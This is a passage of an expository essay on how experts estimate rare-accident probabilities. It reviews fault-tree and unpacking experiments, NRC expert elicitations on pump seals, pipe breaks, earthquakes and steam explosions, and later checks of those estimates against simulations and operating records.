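In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the parts. Armstrong and his co-authors, with another professor, wrote their questions without knowing the answers, but they looked for parts about which people had good general information. They also kept the parts about equally important and the arithmetic simple. A modeller of rare accidents often can't choose the parts this way, because they must match how the accident would unfold.

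People who split a question into parts themselves may do worse than people who are given the parts. In a small trial by Armstrong and colleagues, eleven people who devised their own parts for two questions did worse on both than eleven who received a ready-made version, though with so few people the difference could easily have been chance. Training may help. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) taught people to build their own calculations to check an answer they had been given. The trainees could construct complete and useful calculations, but wrong facts seriously biased the results.

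Engineers also disagree about how to split a problem. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, describe a European exercise from the 1980s in which eight teams estimated how likely the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup supply of cooling water, was to fail at a French plant. At first, the highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. After the teams compared their qualitative analyses but kept their own fault trees, the ratio grew to 36. It fell to 9 when they used a common fault tree, and close to 1 when they also used common data.

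Winkler and colleagues take this as evidence that how a problem is split strongly influences the answer. It does, although by these figures sharing the data narrowed the gap even more than sharing the tree. The exercise could not show which team was right, because nobody knew the true failure probability. Agreement would not have shown that the teams were right either, since eight teams working from one mistaken tree would also have agreed.

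### Branches that nobody misses

*Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people filling in a tree drawn by someone else, as an expert might, would notice if a large part of it were missing. It used the example of a car that won't start. Some participants divided the failures among the branches of a full tree, which included a flat battery, a faulty ignition, trouble with the fuel and "all other problems". Others saw a pruned tree, with some of the main branches removed, and should have added those branches' share of the failures to "all other problems".

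When branches were removed from the tree, people moved very little of those branches' share to "all other problems". People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures in that category. In one pruned version, the missing branches had accounted for another 39%, so the figure should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Most of the missing share went to the branches that were still visible. Car mechanics made much the same mistake, so knowing the subject was not enough to prevent it.

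The leak term in a risk model is the same kind of branch. This result suggests that an expert who looks at a finished tree will underestimate how much it omits. In the experiment, the estimates were too small by a factor of about three. The expert would do better to list possible causes before seeing the tree.

Russo and Kolzow looked for the reason in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). People might forget causes that the tree doesn't bring to mind, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To test these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's source seemed, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. They concluded that the main problem was people failing to think of the missing causes, and that confusion about categories added to it. This is discouraging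 for modellers, because warning people that the tree may be incomplete doesn't bring the missing causes to mind.

Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split in two. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects. A modeller who draws "battery" as one branch and "fuel" as two may shift the estimates towards fuel without adding any information about cars.

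Tversky and Koehler gave a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Listing the ways an event can happen, which they call unpacking, usually raises its judged probability. For example, people gave an average probability of 58% that a random death in the US was from natural causes, but separate judgments for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect, so listing ways to avoid a disaster makes it seem less likely.

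Tversky and Koehler tested whether participants were taking the experimenter's list as a hint about what was likely. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A digit chosen this way could not be a hint, yet the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Tversky and Koehler found the effect weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, which slightly favours the reactor analyst's habit of asking how often something happens. Support theory holds that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the sum is sometimes more than 1 and sometimes less, and extended the theory to allow for this.

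A higher answer after unpacking may be more accurate, if the list reminds people of routes they had forgotten, or less accurate, if it merely makes familiar routes more prominent. An analyst can't tell which from the answers alone. Anyone who chooses the branches can influence the estimates by listing many routes to catastrophe or many ways to prevent it. In a reactor model, records limit this influence, because a pump's failure rate doesn't depend on how someone drew the diagram. Where experts supply every input, the only comparable check is a second tree drawn independently.

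### From almanac questions to rare accidents

In the experiments that favoured splitting, the "extreme" quantities were large counts and measurements, up to about four billion, and never tiny probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to make the opposite error with very small numbers, guessing too high for something like one in ten million. They give the yearly chance of dying of botulism, about 1 in 100 million, as an example of an extremely small number, but they didn't test it.

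Splitting is also unusually well suited to large counts, because most people have some idea of how much a smoker smokes, and anyone can look up the population. But almost nobody knows from experience how fast a crack grows in a reactor pipe or how often an inspection would miss one. If splitting helps there, it will be because specialists know these things or have measured them.

The almanac questions also avoided structural error, because the number of families always equals the population divided by the average family size. A fault tree may have wrong gates or missing branches, and the experiments on pruned trees suggest that the people filling it in won't notice these errors.

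Most participants were students or other members of the public, and specialists might do better. Einhorn (1972) found that a formula combining pathologists' ratings of separate biopsy features predicted the survival of patients with Hodgkin's disease better than the pathologists' overall judgments did. But the formula drew on records of how long patients had lived, and a modeller of catastrophes has no comparable records. Winkler and colleagues report that scientists and engineers training for an NRC reactor study were as overconfident as other groups on general knowledge questions. Experts who repeatedly judge the same kind of event and learn the outcomes, such as weather forecasters predicting rain, can be very well calibrated. Winkler and colleagues thought that splitting a question into parts might also improve experts' probabilities, because people judge simpler questions better, but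 they inferred this from other studies and did not compare the two methods on accident risks.

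## What nuclear expert panels were asked to estimate

In three large nuclear programmes, on severe accidents, pipe breaks and earthquakes, experts mostly estimated parameters, which were then used in models to calculate outcomes. But one panel in the severe-accident programme estimated something much closer to an outcome, the probability that an explosion would burst the containment building, given that the core had melted.

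The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first to use expert judgment extensively, according to Goossens and Cooke's *Expert judgement*. A review committee criticised the study in 1978. The analysts who updated it developed a formal procedure for questioning experts, partly because of this criticism, according to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*.

### Leaking seals and escaping iodine

The NRC completed the update, NUREG-1150, in 1990. It assessed the risk of severe accidents at five American plants. According to the NRC, specialists from across the field judged the most important issues that other methods could not settle, and the project's own staff judged other issues.

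One issue was the seals around the shafts of the pumps that push water through the core. In a station blackout, when a plant loses all its alternating current, cooling water stops reaching the seals and hot reactor water may leak through them. The panel had to estimate how many gallons per minute would leak, and when. The NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, an appendix to NUREG-1150, names three experts, from the manufacturer Westinghouse, the NRC and Atomic Energy of Canada. They agreed on a small tree showing how the parts of a seal could fail, and each then gave probabilities for the events in it. Analysts averaged the results.

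For Sequoyah, a plant in Tennessee with four such pumps, the experts put a probability of 53% on a total leak of 1,000 gallons per minute, starting 90 minutes after the loss of cooling. They put 27% on the seals holding. The rest was spread over leaks of other sizes, some of which grew with time. These numbers entered the event tree for a blackout, where a leak damages the core only if power stays off too long:

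P(core damage, given a blackout) = sum over leaks of P(leak) × P(power still off when that leak uncovers the core)

For the 1,000-gallon leak this is 0.53 × 0.105, or 0.056. All the leaks together give 0.073, so one judgment by three people accounted for about three quarters of the probability of core damage after a blackout. (These figures assume that operators lower the pressure in the steam generators. Without that the total is 0.079.)

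The experts disagreed widely about whether the seals in different pumps would fail together. They settled on a rule that if the same part failed in two pumps, it would fail in all of them. This judgment about a common cause also simplified the calculation.

Because the question was so specific, the answers showed what to change, which a probability of core damage alone would not have done. With a newer material for the rubber rings in the seals, the probability that the seals would hold rose from 27% to about 81%. At Zion, in Illinois, a seal leak after the loss of cooling water was the major contributor to core damage frequency. In 1989 the owner committed to an alternative water supply for the pumps that help cool the seals, and to fitting the new rings when they became available.

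Another panel, of nine experts, estimated how much radioactive material would escape at each stage of an accident. For example, they estimated what fraction of the iodine released from the fuel would pass from the reactor's cooling system into the containment. At low pressure, their median was 50%, with a range from 12% to 99%. They could draw on experiments and computer analyses, and many did their own calculations.

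These were strictly component parameters, but the final estimate was very uncertain because the model multiplied several broad ranges together. For some elements, the mean release to the environment was as much as a thousand times the median. The NRC analysts could not identify any single issue that dominated the uncertainty, so research on just one stage would not have reduced it much.

### Pipe breaks judged against a base case

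For *Estimates of rupture probabilities for nuclear power plant components* (1991), researchers at Pacific Northwest Laboratory asked experts to estimate how likely each component was to rupture. They combined these estimates with existing probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which showed how much each rupture would matter, to decide which components inspectors should check first.

The NRC later needed similar numbers to revise a rule. The rule required every plant's emergency cooling to cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor system, an event engineers widely regarded as extremely unlikely. To base the rule on a smaller break, the staff had to know how often breaks of each size occur. Operating records contained too few breaks to show this, and models of how cracks grow were not reliable enough on their own. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies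 Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829; Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008) describes the expert elicitation that followed.

The twelve panel members included engineers from a manufacturer, a utility, national laboratories and consultancies, and specialists from Sweden and Germany. They estimated how often breaks of six sizes would occur, on average across the American fleet, at three average plant ages. They were asked to leave out stuck-open valves and breaks caused by earthquakes, and to assume that plants would follow the regulations and that inspectors would catch problems as they had before.

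The panellists estimated frequencies by comparison with base cases, which were specific sets of conditions that could lead to a break in a particular system. The organisers and the panel first defined these cases, and a few panel members calculated a frequency for each, some from records of cracks and leaks and others from models of fracture. Each panellist then chose which calculations to rely on, identified the systems and types of damage that seemed most important, and judged how each compared with a base case.

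Suppose the base case breaks twice in ten million years, and a panellist thinks another pipe is five times as likely to break, with a range from half as likely to forty times as likely. The other pipe then breaks an estimated once in a million years, with a range from once in ten million years to eight times in a million. Panellists gave three such ratios for every comparison: a middle value, and lower and upper bounds that each had a 5% chance of being wrong. They also had to explain their reasoning in day-long interviews and could revise their answers after a final group meeting.

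Tregoning and colleagues added up each panellist's answers to get that person's total frequency for each size of break. To allow for overconfidence, they widened the ranges of panellists whose ranges were unusually narrow. The table shows the panel's results for pressurised-water reactors, the more common type in the United States, at an average age of 25 years.

| Opening at least this wide (inches) | Median, per million years at one plant | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
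|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,900 | 7,300 | 690 to 23,000 |
| 1.6 | 140 | 640 | 7.6 to 2,400 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 16 | 0.21 to 61 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.014 to 6.1 |
| 14 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.0004 to 0.58 |
| 31 | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 0.00004 to 0.08 |

About half of the mean for the smallest breaks comes from ruptures of the thin tubes in steam generators, which have happened often enough to be counted. The panellists had to extrapolate much further for the largest breaks. The top of the range is about 33 times the bottom for the smallest breaks and more than 2,000 times the bottom for the largest.

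Even these ranges understate the disagreement, because they are averages of the panellists' own ranges. Individual estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, and the method of combining them affected the results more than any other choice in the analysis. Tregoning and colleagues used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates. If three experts say 1, 10 and 1,000, the geometric mean is about 22, while the ordinary average is 337. The geometric mean stayed close to the middle of the panel's estimates, but it gives little weight to a high estimate from an expert who may have good reason to be worried. Because other methods gave much higher means, they did not recommend any one set of frequencies for all purposes. NRC staff considered the results of all the methods when they chose a break size for the proposed rule.

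The panellists agreed much more about the engineering. Nearly all of them expected breaks to start at welds, and most thought that a small pipe was more likely to break completely than a large pipe was to develop a hole of the same size. For medium breaks at pressurised-water reactors, they estimated a frequency about twenty times the NRC's previous estimate, partly because they were concerned about a form of stress corrosion cracking that the industry had not yet brought under control. A count of past breaks would not have reflected this risk, but if the industry brought the cracking under control, as many panellists expected, a frequency that included it would become too high.

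In a PRA, these numbers are the frequencies of initiating events, such as the hypothetical pipe break in the first section. The panellists did not have to judge whether the emergency cooling would work after such a break.

### Earthquake experts and the hazard curve

An earthquake can start an accident and disable the safeguards at the same time, so analysts need to know how often the ground at a plant will shake hard. A hazard curve gives the frequency, per year, with which shaking exceeds each level. Experts don't draw the curve directly. They map the faults and zones where earthquakes could start, estimate how often each produces earthquakes of a given size, and choose models of how shaking weakens with distance. A calculation then combines these:

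frequency of shaking above a level = sum over possible earthquakes of (frequency of the earthquake) × P(shaking at the site exceeds the level, given that earthquake)

If a fault produces a certain earthquake once in 1,000 years, and one in ten such earthquakes would shake the plant harder than the chosen level, the fault adds 1 in 10,000 per year to the curve at that level. The experts also decide where the faults are and which equations describe the shaking, so they supply part of the model's structure as well as its parameters.

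In the late 1980s two groups used expert judgment to estimate earthquake hazard at nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains, where large earthquakes are rare and their causes poorly understood. One was Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which questioned eleven experts on earthquake sources and five on ground motion for the NRC. The experts answered individually, could use their own data, and did not have to agree. Livermore paired every source expert with every ground-motion expert and ran 50 simulations for each pair, which gave 2,750 possible hazard curves per site.

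The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds, instead formed six teams, each with knowledge of geology, seismology and geophysics. The teams worked from a common database and met in workshops, and each team agreed on one set of answers. EPRI considered ground motion less subjective, so it used three models rather than setting up a panel.

The NRC ran its models of two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, with both sets of curves. The table compares the results with those for accidents that begin inside the plant.

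| Core damage per million reactor-years | Median | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, earthquakes, Livermore | 15 | 116 | 0.4 to 440 |
| Surry, earthquakes, EPRI | 6 | 25 | 0.3 to 100 |
| Surry, internal causes | 23 | 40 | 7 to 130 |
| Peach Bottom, earthquakes, Livermore | 4.4 | 77 | 0.05 to 270 |
| Peach Bottom, earthquakes, EPRI | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.02 to 13 |
| Peach Bottom, internal causes | 1.9 | 4.5 | 0.35 to 13 |

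At Peach Bottom, the Livermore mean is 25 times the EPRI mean for the same plant and fault trees. At Surry, whether earthquakes appear more dangerous than internal failures depends on which experts one uses and whether one compares means or medians.

Most of the difference came from how the two groups handled disagreement and uncertainty. Livermore included more ground-motion models, covering a wider range of opinion, and EPRI's teams were less uncertain about earthquake rates. At some sites on rock, including one ground-motion expert substantially changed Livermore's mean estimate but had little effect on the median.

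NRC analysts accepted both methods as valid and printed the results side by side. They found that the most important accident sequences at Peach Bottom ranked in the same order with either set of hazard curves, so an engineer could see which parts to strengthen without knowing which set was right. But the estimated size of the risk did depend on the hazard curve. In a trial calculation for Peach Bottom, setting the curve at its median cut the mean core damage frequency more than sixfold, while removing all uncertainty about the plant's response and the strength of its parts only roughly halved it. A detailed structural model of the plant did little to reduce the uncertainty that came from the hazard curve, its first input.

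The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published a formal method in 1997 to make such studies more consistent. The method has four levels of effort, and experts are expected to weigh the whole range of defensible models in their field, not only argue for their own. NRC staff later based their general guidance on it. The NRC now relies on a later version, NUREG-2213, which draws on about fifteen years of further hazard studies.

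PEGASOS, which ended in 2004, studied four Swiss nuclear sites at the most demanding level, and its high hazard estimates caused a public dispute. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked for one of the plants, argued in 2005 that the estimates were unrealistic. He said the procedure turned disagreement among experts into extra uncertainty, which raised the calculated hazard, and he compared the estimates with other calculations and with observed earthquakes. Roger Musson and other participants in the study replied that he had misunderstood the role of uncertainty, and that his comparisons were rival hazard calculations with questionable assumptions rather than validation.

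Klügel's worry about uncertainty is reasonable, since the Livermore results show how strongly one expert's views can shift the mean. But a hazard study has to report doubts about which model is right, and leaving them out would lower the hazard estimate without making anyone safer. The disagreement is hard to settle from historical records, because a few centuries of earthquakes provide little evidence about shaking that a site experiences once in 10,000 years.

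### The chance that a steam explosion breaks the containment

If a core melts and falls into the water at the bottom of the reactor vessel, the water may flash into steam so violently that it explodes. In the worst case the explosion tears off the top of the vessel and throws it through the containment building. Engineers call this alpha-mode failure. It would release radioactive material before people nearby had much time to leave.

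NRC staff had concluded that alpha-mode failure, in which a steam explosion in the reactor vessel breaches the containment, was too unlikely to consider further, but a later analysis from Sandia National Laboratories found large uncertainties. In 1984 a panel of thirteen specialists, the Steam Explosion Review Group, met to assess the danger, and the NRC published their findings the next year as *A Review of the Current Understanding of the Potential for Containment Failure*. The NUREG-1150 analysts used the views of the panel and of Marshall Berman, the main author of the Sandia work, to estimate the probability of alpha-mode failure given a core melt at low pressure.

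This question is much closer to asking for a top-level probability than a question about a leak rate is. An expert who answered it directly had to consider how the core melts, how the melt mixes with water, how much of the heat turns into motion and how strong the steel is. Experts could not rule the event out on energy alone, because a melted core holds about a hundred times the energy needed to break either the vessel or the containment. Experiments typically used less than 40 pounds of molten material, while a reactor could contain 280,000 pounds.

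Most panel members split the event into steps and multiplied the probabilities of the steps, but some estimated the probability of the whole event directly, and others ran uncertain physical quantities through a model. The table shows the step probabilities from the experts who gave them.

| Step, given the one before | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Enough melt pours into the water at once | Low for some experts, 0.75 to 1 for others |
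| Melt and water mix on a large scale | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Something triggers an explosion | 1 |
| The top of the vessel becomes a missile able to break the containment | 0.01 to 1, with one expert's range going lower |

Separate estimates for each step showed where the experts disagreed. They accepted that something would trigger an explosion, but not that the melt would first pour and mix in the way an explosion requires. An expert who judged only the event as a whole did not provide this detail, so the NRC analysts could not compare that expert's reasoning with anyone else's. The analysts also could not tell which method was more accurate, because nobody knew the true probability.

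The analysts obtained eleven independent sets of estimates and weighted them equally. The combined median was about 4 in 100,000. The experts' own medians ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, except for two experts who put the probability at zero. A single zero would have made a geometric mean zero, regardless of the other ten estimates. With equal weighting, the expert at 1 in 100 alone raised the group's mean to at least about ten times its median. At Surry, steam explosions accounted for about half of the mean probability that the containment would fail early after core damage, although that probability was still below 1%.

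For steam explosions outside the vessel, at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, the analysts split the question themselves. The danger there was that molten fuel would fall into a pool below the vessel, explode, and knock away the concrete pedestal that holds the vessel up, which could then break the wall around it:

P(wall breaks) = P(explosion) × P(pedestal fails, given an explosion) × P(wall breaks, given that the pedestal fails)

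The first factor, 0.86, was the share of experiments in which an explosion had occurred. The last, 0.17, was the average of two experts' estimates. The analysts knew so little about the pedestal factor that they treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives a mean of 0.5. The product is about 0.07. Splitting the question showed that knowledge about the pedestal was still missing.

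### Theofanous and his critics

T. G. Theofanous, an engineer at the University of California at Santa Barbara, and his colleagues took splitting much further in a four-part study of alpha-mode failure in 1987. They followed the physical causes from the pouring of the melt to the flight of the missile, and did calculations for the links between them. Berman and others criticised the study, and Theofanous (1988), in *Response to "Comments on 'An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure'"*, defended the method as a way of improving judgments over time. He argued that specialists could each work on the link they knew best, and that errors would be easier to expose once people had put their reasoning in writing. He complained that the Sandia study had concluded only that the probability was between 0 and 1. In his view engineers, unlike pure scientists, could not remain agnostic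 and had to recognise when there was enough evidence for a decision.

The mixing of melt and water was the weakest part of the analysis. No suitable experiments existed, so Theofanous and his colleagues tested their model against a second one they had also built. The two agreed closely under comparable assumptions, and the second predicted less mixing under more realistic ones. This comparison gave some reassurance, but it was not independent and could not reveal a mistake common to both models.

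Michael Corradini, vice-chairman of the review group, accepted that the study was a technical advance but warned readers against treating its final number as fact. He pointed out in *Comments on "An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure"* (Corradini 1988) that the team had still used judgment to choose some of the most important inputs, such as how much fuel mixes with water. If engineers fully understood the process and the starting conditions, he argued, the probability for a given accident would be close to 0 or 1. On this view, a number in between measures ignorance. The NUREG-1150 analysts had instead read the experts' numbers as the fraction of core melts that would end in alpha-mode failure. An expert could therefore have understood the same question in either way.

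Corradini also found that the result depended heavily on an assumption outside the dispute over mixing. In the model, the bottom of the vessel could burst first and release some of the pressure. If it never did, the probability of containment failure rose a hundredfold. The reviewers had concentrated on the explosion, and by Corradini's account none of them could assess the structural calculation critically. A panel asked only for the overall probability would have had the same gap in its expertise, but nobody would have known. Theofanous replied that he did not object to more emphasis on the judgment involved, and that contributions from independent researchers would gradually improve that judgment.

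A second review group met in the 1990s. The NRC's *A reassessment of the potential for an alpha-mode containment failure* (NUREG-1524) reports that nine of the group's eleven experts considered the issue resolved from the standpoint of risk, meaning that the probability was very low, that it added little or nothing to a plant's total risk, and that more research was unlikely to change that assessment much. Brunett, Denning and Aldemir (2014), in *A Reassessment of Low Probability Containment Failure Modes and Phenomena*, later reached a similar conclusion. The question had changed from how probable the failure was to whether it was probable enough to matter. Experts can agree on the second question even if their estimates differ tenfold, provided that all the estimates are small enough.

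Alpha-mode failure is a partial exception to the summary at the start, because nuclear experts did estimate an outcome, some without breaking it into parts. But their estimates were conditional on a core melt and served as one input to the PRA, where their effect depended on how often cores melt. None of these panels had to state the yearly probability of a nuclear disaster.

### How current guidance treats the question

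Goossens and Cooke consider a question suitable for an expert panel when the quantity is impractical to measure but there are theories and measurements of related things. This rules out the speed of light, which physicists have already measured, and the existence of God, which no measurements bear on. The spread of a toxic cloud 50 kilometres from its source is suitable, because it is hard to measure at that distance but can be measured at one kilometre. In such cases, an analyst can also ask the experts about quantities with known values and give more weight to the experts who do well. Pipe breaks easily meet this criterion because there are records of cracks and leaks. Steam explosions meet it less clearly, because the experiments were so much smaller than a reactor.

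The NRC's guidance on storing nuclear waste, *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996), allows questions about the value of a parameter, the frequency of future events and the merits of rival models. Its example of a parameter is how easily water flows through a layer of rock that engineers have sampled with only a few boreholes. Kotra, Lee and colleagues were more worried about when to ask experts than about what to ask them. NRC staff had criticised the Department of Energy for planning to rely too much on expert judgment about its proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, when it could have collected more data.

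The 2024 guidance, NUREG-2255, applies to a wider range of subjects. It recommends elicitation when data are sparse or don't apply, or when an issue is very uncertain or too complex to model accurately. The question can still change after the organisers define it. The experts discuss and refine the technical issues, and the organisers run a pilot before anyone gives a final judgment. This lets specialists object to a badly chosen question, as the pump-seal experts could when they drew their own tree.

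NRC staff tested the guidance in three pilot projects, all of which elicited parameters for risk models. The guidance also describes experts' answers going directly into a decision, but its examples of this are tables that rank technical issues by importance, such as those raised by new control room designs, and not probabilities of an accident. Under the guidance, staff who review the most critical safety systems should ask a plant owner for missing information rather than fill gaps in the owner's evidence with judgment.

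## How far the nuclear models have been checked

Engineers can check a nuclear risk model by comparing an expert panel's estimate with later evidence, having several teams analyze the same system, tracing real equipment failures through the event trees, or counting accidents. The numbers for individual parts have done much better in these checks than the top-level probabilities, for which there is far less evidence.

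### Pipe breaks, twenty years on

The panel behind NUREG-1829 estimated how often reactor pipes break by comparing them with a few calculated base cases, using what engineers knew in 2004. Twenty years later the NRC revived its plan for a rule that would rely on these estimates, partly so that plants could use more highly enriched fuel. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues therefore recalculated four of the base cases with newer tools in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* (2025).

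The computer code Extremely Low Probability of Rupture (xLPR) simulates a weld month by month for 80 years. Cracks start, grow, leak and sometimes break the pipe. Each simulation draws different values for uncertain quantities, such as the stress that welding left in the metal. A break counts only if no detectable leak came first, because operators would shut down a leaking plant.

Researchers ran 5,000 simulations in which a crack formed in a weld on a 30-inch pipe at a pressurised-water reactor. Only about 1.7% of such welds would crack, so these runs represent about 286,000 welds. None broke without warning. When an event never happens in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. Here the limit is about 1 in 100,000 over the whole simulation, or 175 in a billion per year at the 60-year mark.

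Sallaberry and colleagues made a second estimate from operating records, multiplying the rate at which American welds develop flaws by the probability that a flaw leads to a break. The table compares the two methods for breaks that leak more than 100 gallons per minute, after 60 years of operation.

| Pipe | xLPR, breaks per billion years | Operating records, breaks per billion years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
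| Pressurised-water reactor, 30-inch | At most 175 | 18 | 10 |
| Pressurised-water reactor, 10-inch | 132 | 71 | 2 |
| Boiling-water reactor, 28-inch | 6,670 | 121 | 55 |
| Boiling-water reactor, 12-inch | 16,700 | 41 | 400 |

Different assumptions explain much of the gap. In the boiling-water simulations, every weld had a crack from the first day and nobody treated the metal to slow the crack's growth, while the estimate from records was based on the assumption that plants had treated every weld. The simulations also used high loads, which had already produced a nearly hundredfold difference in 2004. A few of the simulated 12-inch pipes broke in the first month, which Sallaberry and colleagues thought was probably physically unrealistic. The two boiling-water figures work out to only two and five broken pipes in 5,000 simulations. For the 30-inch pipe, a more typical pattern of stress lowers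 the xLPR limit from 175 to 34, which is about twice the estimate from records.

The xLPR results fell within or below the range of the original base-case calculations. This test is easy to pass, because the four original results for the 30-inch pipe at 25 years ranged from about 1 in 100 billion to about 1 in 10 million per year. It also tests only the panel's starting points, not the comparisons the panellists made from them.

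EPRI ran its own xLPR study and got results of a similar order of magnitude to those in NUREG-1829. Dijamco, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report*, accepted the study for the NRC. They acknowledged that the range in NUREG-1829 was large, and considered a result inside it sufficient confirmation. But a result is more likely to fall inside a wider range, so agreement with it is weaker evidence.

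EPRI's findings about warning time are more useful. The code produced 27,000 large breaks at the weld where the pipe leaves the reactor vessel when the analysts ignored inspections and leak detection, and none when they included both. They estimated that at least 19 months would normally pass between a detectable leak and a large break, which leaves ample time to shut down. NRC staff still relied on some judgment to compare types of weld across a plant, because the code handles one weld at a time. They assumed about 100 welds of the less vulnerable type and gave each a rupture probability of one in a million over 80 years, because nobody had calculated the real figure.

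The estimate from operating records is only partly independent of the panel. It multiplies the rate of flaws by the probability that a flaw becomes a break. American plants had one flaw that went all the way through the weld of the 30-inch pipe in 7,163 weld-years up to 2004, and none in the next 3,371. Too few pipes have broken to show how often a flaw becomes a break, so Sallaberry and colleagues took that probability from the panel's report, NUREG-1829. The records are therefore a test of the flaw rate only, and that rate depends on the statistical method. The updated rate is about 1.3 per 100,000 weld-years, while a plain count over both periods gives 9.5.

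For the three largest break sizes, the updated frequencies are at least ten times lower than the panel's. Sallaberry and colleagues attribute this to better alloys, changes in water chemistry, more inspections and treatments that relieve stress in the welds. The panel's estimates may therefore have been right for the pipes as they were in 2004.

The record of actual ruptures in the thin tubes of steam generators shows the same effect. NUREG-1829 used a frequency of 0.0035 ruptures per reactor-year, based on four US ruptures between 1987 and 2002. At that rate, the roughly 65 US pressurised-water reactors would have had four or five more between 2005 and 2024, but they had none. Most plants had by then installed new steam generators with tubes made of a more resistant alloy.

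Nobody can test the figures for large pipes this way, because no power reactor has ever had a large pipe break. By the same rule of 3/n, some 20,000 reactor-years worldwide without one show only that the frequency is probably below 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year. The panel's mean for the largest pipes was about 3 in 100 million, so the record would also be compatible with a figure 5,000 times higher. The xLPR code did well when its developers tested it against plants where inspectors had found cracks or very small leaks, but they had no large breaks to test it on.

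Outside reviewers have mostly examined the panel's procedure. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, judged the elicitation sound and the use of the geometric mean reasonable, but called every way of combining opinions a compromise. At a 2007 meeting, NRC staff defended the geometric mean as close to the middle of the group's opinion, which was what they had set out to find (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee*, 2007). The chairman, George Apostolakis, called this a tautology. A good procedure makes a good estimate more likely, but only breaks, or their absence over a long enough time, can show whether the frequencies are right.

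### Separate teams on the same system

If several teams model the same system without consulting each other, the spread of their answers shows how much the result depends on the analyst. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, ran a series of such benchmark exercises in the 1980s. In the one on a French plant's backup water supply, the highest estimate was at one point 36 times the lowest.

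A later exercise dealt with human error, which is harder to model than failures of pumps and valves. Fifteen teams from eleven countries estimated how likely staff were to make mistakes during maintenance and during a disturbance at the plant. Their estimates differed by orders of magnitude, even between teams that used the same method.

If two estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of 36, at least one is wrong by a factor of 6 or more. The benchmark exercises are the best evidence on how reproducible the models are, and they suggest that a single team's figure for one system can easily be several times too high or too low.

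### The Lewis review and the near misses

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group endorsed fault trees and event trees and recommended that the NRC use them more widely. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it was sure that the study greatly understated the uncertainty. It blamed a lack of data and poor statistics, among other things. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, a stuck valve and mistakes by operators led to severe core damage at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania.

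The Lewis group had also recommended that analysts study accident precursors as they occur. A precursor is a real event that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. The NRC started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in response. Minarick and Kukielka published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They screened about 19,400 reports of events at American plants between 1969 and 1979, examined 529 closely and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which they considered significant.

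For each precursor they drew an event tree and calculated the probability that core damage would have followed. If an initiating event had occurred, they used the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail. If a safeguard had been out of order but nothing had called on it, they also needed the chance of an initiating event during that time. Suppose that one of the two cooling trains in the invented reactor of the first section is broken for a month. Core damage then requires a pipe break in that month and the failure of the other train, either by itself or through the common cause:

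0.001 × 1/12 × 0.011 ≈ 0.9 in a million

If a pipe had broken while both trains were working, the probability would have been 0.0011, about 1,200 times higher than for the broken train. *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* (Forester), a later study in the series, used a threshold of one in a million, so the broken train would have fallen just short. It found 109 precursors at 51 reactors in 1982 and 1983.

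Minarick and Kukielka added up the probabilities and divided by the reactor-years of operation to estimate the core damage frequency. They got between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, roughly 35 to 90 times the core-melt frequency in the *Reactor Safety Study*. The three events that contributed most were a fire among the control cables at Browns Ferry in Alabama, a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California, and the accident at Three Mile Island, which did damage the core.

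The individual inputs agreed much better than the totals. Many of the initiating-event frequencies and safeguard failure probabilities in the precursor data were within a factor of 10 of the study's medians. This is a loose standard, because two tenfold errors in the same direction multiply to a hundredfold error. A model's inputs can therefore each be within a factor of 10 of the data while its total differs from the data by much more.

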